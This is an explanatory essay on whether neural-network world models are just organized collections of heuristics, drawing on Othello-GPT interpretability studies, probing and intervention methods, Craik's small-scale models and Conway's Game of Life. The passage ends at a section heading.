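# Are world models just well-organized collections of heuristics?

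## What do "world model" and "heuristic" mean in this dispute?

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal structure that represents the state of some domain, such as the position in a board game or the layout of a room, and that the network uses to produce its output. Under stronger definitions, it also represents how that state changes. A heuristic is a simple rule that depends on a small part of the input or internal state and pushes the output in one direction. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks have reported both, sometimes in the same network. They disagree about whether a network that runs on heuristics therefore lacks a world model, or whether a world model is just a large, well-organized set of heuristics. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from the vocabulary. *Beyond World Models* (2025) notes that "world model"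 has no universally accepted definition, and writers use "heuristic" at least as loosely.

### Small-scale models

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people predict events in three steps. They translate the outside situation into symbols, work from those symbols to others, and translate the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can design a bridge this way, without a bridge inside their head, and end up with much the same information as someone who built one haphazardly and then measured its strength. Craik thought that certain machines do the same thing and that brains might work like them.

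Craik defined a model as any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the moment. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies, and the total rises and falls as the water does at a given place. Such models are useful because they are cheap, fast and convenient. The designers of the liner Queen Mary tested a model in a tank because nobody can afford to try out plans on full-sized ships. An animal that carried a "small-scale model" of its surroundings in its head could likewise try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Craik added that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, so something that made occasional errors could still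 be a model.

Recent definitions are stricter. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) compared several from the AI literature and identified their common features. Under these definitions, a world model captures something causal about the world and is abstract or compressed, unlike a large set of statistical associations. It also takes little work to use and is relevant to the system's tasks.

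Mitchell illustrates these demands with models of the solar system, borrowing a ranking by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. An orrery is a mechanical model whose moving parts carry the planets round the Sun, so a user can turn it to another date and see where everything stands. A look-up table of past positions can give only the positions it already holds, and Mitchell doubts that it counts as a model. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy's scheme fits neither description well. In it, each planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. With enough adjustment, the circles predict the planets' positions tolerably well. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggested that Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of a board game, may resemble the epicycles more than an orrery, because its predictions are nearly always right but its mechanism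 is neither economical nor easy to adapt to, say, a larger board.

Mitchell uses "causal" in slightly different senses in the two essays. In Part 1, it refers to causes and effects in the world, which the model is supposed to capture. In Part 2, Mitchell calls Othello-GPT's internal board causal because researchers changed the network's predictions by altering it, so there the word refers to causes inside the network. A stored list of weather forecasts could be causal in the second sense, by driving every decision a program makes, and still contain nothing about what makes it rain.

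Craik's tide predictor is also hard to distinguish from the epicycles, because both use closely related mathematics to reproduce a complicated motion by adding up simple periodic ones. Craik called the predictor a model because its output parallels the tide and because using it is easier than waiting for high water. By that standard, a sum of many small contributions can be a model. By Mitchell's standard, whether it is one depends on how many contributions there are, how much work they take to use, and whether they still work when the task changes.

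### Three meanings of "heuristic"

Writers on neural networks have inherited two attitudes to heuristics, one that sees them as useful tools and one that sees them as a source of error. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, trace the word from the Greek for "serving to find out or discover" to the mathematician George Polya, who held that one needs heuristics to find a proof and analysis to check it. Herbert Simon, who had studied with Polya, argued in the 1950s that people look for good-enough solutions because the best ones are often out of reach. For the same reason, engineers and AI researchers used heuristics to make computers smart. Then in the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published experiments that traced errors of human judgement to heuristics, and the word came to suggest second-rate thinking.

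People who call a rule a heuristic may mean that it is local (it depends on a small part of the input or state), inexact (it sometimes gives the wrong answer), or narrow (it helps with only one task or one kind of case). These properties are independent, as some chess rules show. "A pawn cannot step forward onto an occupied square" is local, since it depends on two squares, but it never fails and players need it in every phase of the game. "The side with the more valuable pieces will win" requires looking at the whole board and applies to nearly every position, but it is inexact. "If only the two kings remain, the game is a draw" also requires looking at the whole board and never fails, but it is narrow because it covers a single ending.

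The best-known cautionary examples involve rules with all three properties, which helps explain why people often fail to distinguish the properties. Mitchell recounts the case of a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training set, malignant lesions were more often photographed with a ruler, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. That rule depends on a patch of the image, is often wrong, and is useless outside that collection of photographs.

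Gigerenzer and Brighton define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore information, and they deny that ignoring information must reduce accuracy. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The rule goes through the available cues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that differs between the cities. Across 20 studies it used 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately. "Heuristic" therefore cannot just mean "worse approximation", though the result does not show that simple rules are better everywhere. For Gigerenzer and Brighton, the real question is which rules suit which environments.

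In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) describes a rule that is fallible but extremely broad. If readers are told that Mary was in London, took a step towards a man and slapped him, they will say that the slap took place in London, even though a step can occasionally take someone out of London. Williamson calls this the persistence heuristic, with the slogan "Small changes don't matter". People apply it to presidents, apples, hairlines and borrowed books, and he notes that computer databases depend on it too, since nobody can check every address every second. He declines to say whether a heuristic must be fallible by definition.

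The sentence "this network uses only heuristics" can be a harmless remark or a serious criticism, depending on what "heuristic" means. The pseudonymous writer Sodium (2024), in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that the network has learned from its training data. This definition doesn't imply that the function is ever wrong, or that it is useful for only one thing. Mitchell worries that large collections of heuristics are too narrow and break down in sufficiently novel situations. Evidence that a rule is local doesn't address this worry until someone has also tested how widely the rule works.

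### Rules that build a state and rules that read one

There is a further ambiguity in where the heuristics sit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera observes the room, the network turns the image into internal activations, and it turns those activations into commands for the motors. In symbols, the network computes a function f that splits into two stages, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ runs from image to activations and f₂ from activations to motor commands. Now let φ(w) be the robot's position on a simplified floor plan when the real room is in state w, and let α(w) be what the camera records. The activations contain a world model, on this definition, if some simple function g recovers the position from them:

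g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The restriction to simple functions matters, because without it almost anything would count.

Heuristics can appear in either stage. The robot's first stage might include the rule "if a skirting board fills the left of the picture, the robot is close to the left wall", which helps to build the state. Hundreds of such rules, suitably combined, might place the robot on its floor plan. A researcher who uncovered them would have explained how the world model works, not shown that it doesn't exist. The later stage might include the rule "if the battery is low and the charger is to the left, turn left", which reads the state. This rule may be crude, but it requires something in the network to already represent where the charger is.

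A set of rules that go straight from image to motors without estimating a position, such as "if there is a brown patch at the bottom of the picture, turn right", would count against a world model. People also use rules like this. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player can catch a ball that is already high in the air by fixing their gaze on it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player gets to where the ball comes down without calculating where that is or estimating distance, speed, wind or spin.

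Researchers who build planning systems make a similar distinction for practical reasons. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a world model describes how states evolve, while a planner queries it and chooses actions that serve some objective. The same model can support several planners. Confusing the two makes failures hard to trace, since a bad action may come from a wrong prediction or from a poor search through correct ones. Similarly, a game-playing network could represent the board perfectly and still blunder because it uses bad rules to choose moves from that representation.

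A system can also be able to use a map without being able to make one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every possible question about that map, so no test on it could distinguish them. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a new environment. One records a new map, and the other keeps the old one because it has no procedure for turning reports into maps.

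Williamson's persistence heuristic is a basic building rule. Any system that tracks a changing situation needs some way to carry forward whatever the latest event did not change. In chess the rule is exact, because squares that a move does not touch stay as they were. A rule can therefore be a heuristic by anyone's account and also a necessary part of a world model.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the design behind the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model, and moves in a model of a game. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a single token. The network first converts the token into a long list of numbers that represents the token and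 its position in the sequence. This list passes through a stack of blocks, each of which adds its own numbers to those in the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token has its own.

Every block contains two layers. The attention layer fetches information from the streams of earlier tokens, so that "bank" comes to mean the edge of a river if "water" and "mud" occurred shortly before. The other layer, a multi-layer perceptron, consists of neurons that each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, if the sum is high enough, add a contribution back. After the last block, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Training sets the weights, while activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input.

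A neuron that responds when certain conditions hold, and then pushes the residual stream in some direction, works much like a heuristic. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, also add to the stream. Even a transformer that had learned an elegant procedure would therefore consist of many simple contributions that later layers combine, so finding such contributions does little to settle the dispute. Researchers also have to find out what the contributions add up to and whether later computations depend on the total.

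That is hard to do by inspection. According to superposition, a widely used but unsettled theory, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so a single neuron may help represent dozens of unrelated things. Researchers therefore rely heavily on two indirect methods.

### What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether some fact can be read from them. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and label each set with the fact in question, such as whether a given square on the board is empty. They then train the probe on some of this data and test it on the rest. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, but a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, which Mitchell explains makes its successes hard to interpret.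 If the activations held only a compressed record of the moves so far, a strong enough probe could work out the board from that record, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so.

Even a linear probe may reveal more about the data than about the network. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a surprising amount of information about geography and society, in roughly linear form. Li and colleagues give a more abstract example, based on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system's state has n dimensions and we record one number from it at each moment, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct the whole state. A network that only stored recent readings side by side would therefore seem to have discovered the hidden system.

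Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if the simple kind of probe that finds it in the network's activations fails on the raw input. They call it "emergent" only if such a probe fails on the output too, since a network trained to report the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment somewhere. Where input and activations differ too much in size for a fair comparison, they suggest scrambling the input with a random function and checking whether a probe still succeeds.

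None of this shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose activations divide into two parts. One part contains a perfect model of the world, but every later computation depends only on the other. A probe would detect the world model even though the network never used it. Wu separates three findings that reports on networks often merge: that a researcher can recover information about location from the activations, that the system uses this information to tell places apart, and that the system uses spatial relations to infer routes. A successful probe supports the first and makes the other two more plausible, but they need evidence of their own.

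Some of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a network's activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI studied a network they had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held that pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

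These experiments show that a representation has effects, though the effects may be partial. Sentiment influences the next character of a review without determining it, and Li and colleagues distinguish such cases from a "causally complete" model, whose state fully determines the output. Pushing a network to ten times its usual range is also somewhat artificial, since the network may then behave as it never would otherwise. A failed intervention is only weak evidence that a representation has no effect, because a transformer may write and read the same information at several layers, and a change at one layer leaves the information at the others intact.

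A successful intervention on a board or a floor plan doesn't show whether the network produced that state with one compact procedure or many separate heuristics. It also doesn't show that the network represents how the state will change. Li and colleagues deliberately define a world model by the state alone and leave the effects of actions to later work, so their definition is easier to satisfy than the ones Mitchell collected.

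### Three positions

Those who think that world models and heuristics are different kinds of thing stress coherence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes bags of heuristics as disconnected rules of thumb that fit particular situations, sometimes contradict each other, and never form a consistent whole. It compares them to the blind men who touch different parts of an elephant and conclude that they have found a snake, a tree and a rope. On this view, adding more heuristics would not make them coherent. But "coherence" is close to a metaphor until someone specifies which property of a network it refers to and how to test for it.

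Others see a scale with simple rules at one end and full models at the other. Andreas's ranking of models can be read this way. Beckmann and Queloz describe a hierarchy of mechanisms in language models that runs from memorized fragments of text, through word statistics and shallow heuristics, up to compact circuits that capture a general principle. A single model may use several levels at once, so they want researchers to ask which mechanisms carry out a given task. Li and colleagues also allow for mixtures. They say that a network that only approximately satisfies their definition may be combining a world model with heuristics. However, it is hard to say what the scale measures. Kelvin's tide predictor would rank high for accuracy and efficiency but low for causal content, because it doesn't model the moon or gravity.

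Sodium defends a version of the view that the contrast between world models and heuristics is empty. On this account, networks may well search, plan and hold maps of the world, but they do all of it through heuristics, and the world model itself is probably a series of them. Sodium concedes the view's main weakness, that you can break basically anything down into a large enough bag of heuristics. A description that fits every network cannot distinguish one from another. Sodium replies that the view makes a prediction that could turn out to be false, namely that humans will be able to understand the heuristics once they are found. But nobody can follow what a computer is doing by reading its logic gates one at a time, even though each gate is easy to understand. Two navigation systems might both consist entirely of simple rules, yet one might find its way around a closed street while the other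 gets lost. Anyone who calls the contrast empty has to describe that difference in some other way.

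## How can a network hold an accurate board and compute it with hundreds of local rules?

The dispute over bags of heuristics began with Othello-GPT, the small network that Mitchell compared to Ptolemy's epicycles. Researchers first found that the network holds an accurate representation of the board, which nobody had described to it. Others then found signs that it computes this board using many separate rules, at least one of which regularly gives wrong results.

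In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same player. Every trapped disc then changes colour. Suppose A4, at the top edge of the board, is empty, the two squares below it, B4 and C4, hold white discs, and the next one, D4, holds a black disc. If Black plays on A4, B4 and C4 turn black. If D4 were empty, Black would trap nothing in that column, and the move would be legal only if it trapped a disc in another direction.

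Discs never leave the board, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied. The discs' colours are much harder to work out, because a disc can change colour many times. To find them, a person would normally replay the game on a board.

### The board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained an eight-block transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens. They trained the network only to predict the next move, without telling it that the tokens named squares or that A4 was next to B4. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That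 copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Small neural networks used as probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the probes used an untrained network's activations.

The interventions gave stronger evidence. The researchers chose a square in a position and adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc there. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and wrongly included ones. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In a second set of a thousand cases, the altered boards could not be reached in any legal game, and the errors averaged 0.06, compared with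 2.59. The network had never been trained on a game that passed through those positions, so it is hard to explain its predictions unless later computations read the board from the activations.

Only a nonlinear probe had worked, so the probe might have been computing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so that every disc's label swaps after each turn. A linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white as labels to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours". The network had been encoding discs relative to the player about to move, which the first researchers hadn't thought to look for.

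Interventions also became simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. They also found a linear direction for whether the latest move had flipped a given square. Subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network represents something about how the board changes as well as the board itself.

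### One rule and its mistakes

None of this explains how the network turns a list of moves into a board. In the summer of 2024, a team in the MATS research training programme set out to reverse-engineer that step and the later one from board to legal moves.

They began with the easy part, whether a square is blank. According to the team's note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the token's own embedding records the square that a player has just filled, and some attention heads in the first layer pass this information on to later positions. Ownership is harder, and the team investigated it by following one square in one game. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces a change in the network's reading of C4 back to a single neuron, number 421 in layer 1. (Researchers usually call the blocks of a transformer layers, and the team numbered them from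 0 to 7.)

This neuron implements a rule: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This makes sense because if the player who moved on A4 captured discs down the column, that player now owns those squares. It is now the opponent's turn, so the squares are "theirs" from the opponent's point of view.

But the rule never checks that the capture ran down the column rather than along the top row or a diagonal. In 13 of the 50 games the team examined, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs" when A4 was played. In six of these, one of the two squares was blank, and neuron 421 correctly did not fire. The team worked out how this happens when B4 is the blank square. Three attention heads carry the information about whether B4 appeared earlier in the game, and if it didn't, a neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421. In the other seven games, both squares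 were occupied, but at least one belonged to the player about to move. The neuron fired anyway and pushed the network's representation of the board in the wrong direction.

Later layers corrected the errors, and the network had the right answer by layer 4 in all seven games. In one game, the probe classified B4 and C4 as "theirs" at layer 2, gave no clear result at layer 3, and correctly classified them as "mine" at layer 4. Even where the rule works, it is only a partial explanation. In the first case the team studied, it accounted for 20–25% of the change in the network's reading of C4, and two other neurons that push the same column towards "theirs" also contributed substantially.

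This is a heuristic in all three senses distinguished earlier. It is local, since it depends on three squares, and it is inexact. The team found that it is also narrow, because it doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. The network had not learned "captured lines change hands" as one rule that applies everywhere.

The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics. They also saw the probe's readings of many squares rise and fall repeatedly through layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if many fallible rules were contributing to each reading. They said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules. The evidence for this half of their account is fairly weak, since they traced one ownership rule in detail and conjectured that very many others like it exist.

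### From the board to legal moves

The evidence on the second step is more systematic. A move is legal if a line of enemy discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs. These patterns differ in direction and length, and there are 15 to 18 for each square and 1,036 for the whole board. The team treated individual neurons as detectors for these patterns and scored them by F1, which is high only if a detector rarely misses a pattern and rarely reports one that isn't there. A perfect score is 1.

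They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. Each detected a group of patterns that all made the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 alone covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. Unlike the A4 rule, these detectors are almost never wrong, so they are heuristics only in the sense that they are local and narrow.

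The team switched off pattern neurons to check that the network uses them. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because several neurons support each move. In layer 7, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15% on average, so these neurons normally lower it. The team suspected that they help to even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in training.

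Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. Corner squares, for example, cannot be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal late in the game, so a neuron that tracks the move number can provide a rough estimate of whether they are legal without any information about the board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), including two members of the earlier team, automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is E2 theirs?", to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in how strongly 913 of the 2,048 neurons fired. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these rule-like neurons with their trees, but its performance fell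 sharply when they deleted the neurons.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules were as specific as the trees implied. For each square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, and deleted the neurons that responded to the first. When only the first pattern was present, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when only the second was present. Outside the centre of the board, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The rules are therefore specific, but most moves' probabilities did not fall this far even without the neurons that supposedly detected the pattern, and the researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit short rules.

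### Why a transformer may have no flip calculator

The network learned hundreds of local rules instead of the simple rule of Othello, but this may not be a failure. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on the team's findings, doubted that a transformer could use the simple rule the way a person would.

A transformer cannot update an Othello board after every move the way the obvious program would, by taking the finished board from move 29 and calculating which discs move 30 flips. An attention head can only fetch what earlier layers have written at earlier positions in the sequence. Suppose the network finishes its board in layer 5. The finished board for move 29 is then available only from layer 6 onwards, but the network also has to compute the board for move 30 in layers 0 to 5, so the new board is already complete by the time the network can read the old one.

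A "flip calculator", a component that only works out which discs a move flips, would therefore need its own past results as input, which the architecture doesn't provide. The network could in principle use one layer per move, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers. Nanda and colleagues noticed the same limit, so they were surprised to find that the network represents flipped discs.

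One position can pass only a partly computed board to a later one. To nostalgebraist, "partly computed" here seems to mean "probably right, on the basis of heuristics". The A4 rule fits this description well. It makes a quick guess in layer 1, before any finished board is available to check it against, and later layers correct the guess. The network could instead, for example, complete the top half of the board before the bottom half, but this would waste capacity whenever all the play was in one half. Rules that worked anywhere on the board might not use fewer resources either, because the network would still have to apply each one separately at every square, all in the same pass.

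The argument rules out a procedure that replays the game move by move, but there may still be a compact procedure suited to parallel computation. nostalgebraist admitted not having thought very hard about the alternatives. Another commenter pointed out that even an ordinary program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If the checks all ran at once, an observer without the source code might mistake them for a mass of unrelated rules. Fast parallel circuits for adding numbers look similar, and in more complicated circuits some branches produce false results that others have to suppress. A short description could therefore generate a long list of local rules, including some wrong ones. The A4 rule's failure to carry over to other parts of the board is evidence against such a description, but it is evidence from only one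 rule.

Later work also suggests that the network is more systematic than a collection of separate rules. Jim Maar's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), describes a "previous color circuit", which concerns the colour a square had earlier in the game. Singh and colleagues cite Maar for global circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and say these are not rule-based in their sense. Carrying old colours forward is a version of Williamson's persistence heuristic. Maar also looked for local rules, each defined by how many discs have to flip in a given direction before the line reaches a disc of the other side. The two studies conflict mainly over the word "independent". If a general mechanism carries the old board forward while local rules supply the changes, the rules are parts of a larger procedure, even if nobody has yet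 written it down.

### One board, many rules

Whether Othello-GPT is a model or a bag of heuristics depends on which part of it we consider. The board is a shared state that many different sequences of moves set and many later computations read. Changing it changes the predictions in the way the rules of Othello require. The update that produces the board and the step from board to moves both seem to depend heavily on local rules, but the rules in the second step need the board as input. Nanda described the same arrangement in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, with many early circuits jointly computing one world model that many late circuits each use.

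This reading would be weaker if the network kept several separate boards for different purposes. To check for extra copies, Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 5, where it was 99.4% accurate. They then erased the directions the probe used and trained a new one, which was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels. There was no second linear copy at that point in the network, although the test could have missed a nonlinear one.

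A sceptic might still say that the board is itself a bag, made up of 192 unrelated detectors, one for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that assumes more organization. It learns a vector r for each square s and a vector f for each label c, and converts the network's activations into a matrix B. The score for the claim that square s has label c is then

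score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

so every square uses the same three label vectors. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the separate linear probes needed 98,304. Much of that saving is automatic, however. A choice among three labels depends only on the differences between their scores, so two directions per square are enough, which already reduces the count to 65,536. The layout of the square vectors is better evidence of organization, because they lie on a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board are visible. When Lee and colleagues used the factored probe to edit the board, the network's predictions followed with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

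Changing the rules of the game is another way to separate the state from the update. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and an update rule. They trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and its variants. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards in different games.

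The mixed networks largely shared one board representation across games. Chawla and colleagues found directions by probing ordinary Othello, and these could edit the board in a variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions. The representations diverged where the rules conflicted, and a circuit in the middle layers influenced which set of rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening. Evidently, one format for the state can work with several update rules, so the format and the rules are separable in practice.

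Networks other than Othello-GPT also appear to represent the board. A 2025 replication covered seven language models, and Chawla and colleagues cite it as evidence that the finding holds across architectures and training methods. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in a transformer trained to solve Sudoku. Its linear representation is organized around substructures of the puzzle instead of individual cells, and localized constraint checkers read this representation, much as Othello-GPT's pattern neurons read its board. These results are evidence that other networks hold a shared state and, in the Sudoku case, that local rules read it, but they don't show that other networks compute their states with rules like the one for A4.

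Even in Othello-GPT, building the board and reading it are not fully separate. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where all 64 squares were correct with the layer where the legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct first, and increasingly often as the game went on. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so cruder cues may be enough. Yet when the researchers edited the network's internal board in late positions, the predictions still followed, with 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99. The network seems to use both a shortcut and the board. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), which found a faithful internal map in a network trained on random walks through Manhattan, recommends looking for several complementary strategies like these rather than one self-contained model at a single layer.

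## Is every physical world model made of local rules?

Othello-GPT relies on local rules both to build its board and to find legal moves on it. Some people would expect the same of any world model, because they think a physical system has nothing else to work with. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A world model inside a brain or a computer is a physical mechanism.
2. A physical mechanism consists of parts that respond only to their immediate inputs.
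3. A part that responds only to its immediate inputs follows a simple rule, or heuristic.
4. So a world model is a collection of heuristics.

The argument doesn't depend on facts about any particular network, so if it is sound, it applies equally to Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys respond only to the parts that touch them.

Sodium's post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* states the conclusion most fully, although it relies more on research on networks than on physics. Sodium counts any Boolean or arithmetic operation, and any look-up, as a heuristic. One heuristic might add 5 to a network's "dog" direction when the network has detected both a dog's ears and snout. Another might return "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In Sodium's account, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and the network handles unfamiliar inputs by combining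 heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. Even search and planning, on this view, are built from heuristics.

### From parts to the whole

It is hard to deny that a world model is a physical mechanism, at least in this dispute. Astronomers' equations are also models, but this dispute is about structures inside a working system, as Craik's argument was.

The parts of a physical world model also respond only to their immediate inputs, but those inputs can be very informative. A neuron in a late layer of a transformer reads a residual stream that may already represent the whole board. If a neuron in a chess network added up the values of all the pieces, it would respond only to its immediate inputs, but the rule "the side with the more valuable pieces will win" is not local in the sense of depending on a small part of the position.

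Most of the argument's problems are in the third premise. A neuron's response is simple to compute, since it is a weighted sum followed by a cut-off. But Sodium's definition also requires a heuristic to be interpretable, which physics doesn't guarantee. If networks represent many unrelated things with the same neurons, a single neuron's response may not be a rule about dogs, towers or anything else we have a word for.

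Even if every part did follow an interpretable rule, the premises would show only that the rules are local, not that they are inexact or narrow. The argument seems to support worries about mistakes and unfamiliar cases only because the meaning of "heuristic" changes from a local rule to an inexact or narrow one.

"Collection" is ambiguous too. In a bag of heuristics, many contributions add up without together forming a single procedure. The premises describe each part separately, so they don't specify whether the parts are alike, what order they act in, or whether they pass results to one another. Two machines could therefore satisfy all three premises and be organized completely differently.

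### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how much the organization matters. The philosopher Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, recommends it to every philosophy student as a source of thought experiments. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell turns on or stays on. Otherwise it turns off or stays off. All cells change at once, and there are no other rules.

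Some patterns travel across the grid. The simplest is the glider, which has five cells:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At tick 0, the topmost "on" cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it turns off. The empty cell just below it has five, so it stays off. The empty cell below the middle of the bottom row has three, so it turns on. After four ticks, the original shape has reappeared one cell further down and one cell further right. The rule has no terms for gliders, directions or movement, but it predicts the glider's position exactly for any number of ticks.

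Now suppose someone watches one glider for 100 ticks and writes down what they see. Their list has entries such as "at tick 4, these five cells are on". Each entry concerns only a few cells, so it is about as local as Conway's rule, and each is correct for the glider they watched. But if the glider starts one column further to the right, every entry is wrong. The list also fails if the glider runs into an "eater", a small pattern that destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. Conway's rule alone is enough to predict the collision, but the list still shows the glider moving on as before. The observer could add entries for other starting points and for eaters, but they would then need more for every other kind of collision.

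Conway's rule and the list both consist of local rules, so locality can't explain why only Conway's rule works in new situations. Conway's rule is also uniform (the same for every cell), exact (right for every arrangement), and iterated (each board it produces becomes the input for the next tick). The list has these advantages only for the one history it records.

The form of the rules doesn't explain the difference either. A cell and its eight neighbours can be on or off in 512 combinations, so we could write Conway's rule as a table of 512 isolated if-then statements. The game would run the same way as long as every cell used the same table at every tick. Complexity theorists have a related idea. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, which they call uniform if a single program can generate all of them. Conway's rule gives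 us the circuit for a grid of any size. Without the uniformity requirement, a family of circuits could have the answers built in.

Life's local rule is exact, but Life also has heuristics, which describe larger patterns of cells. Dennett observes that people who study Life soon stop talking about cells and start talking about gliders and eaters, which move, collide and persist although no cell ever moves. Their generalizations about these patterns need words like "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris can break a glider. For example, "a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks" is short, widely applicable and occasionally wrong.

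Models of the real world are never exact, but Life can still show that a local rule can be both exact and broad, and one example is enough to show that. Nor can exactness be a requirement for being a model. Dennett points out that scientists often choose simplifications they know to be wrong, as when engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

### Networks that learn Life

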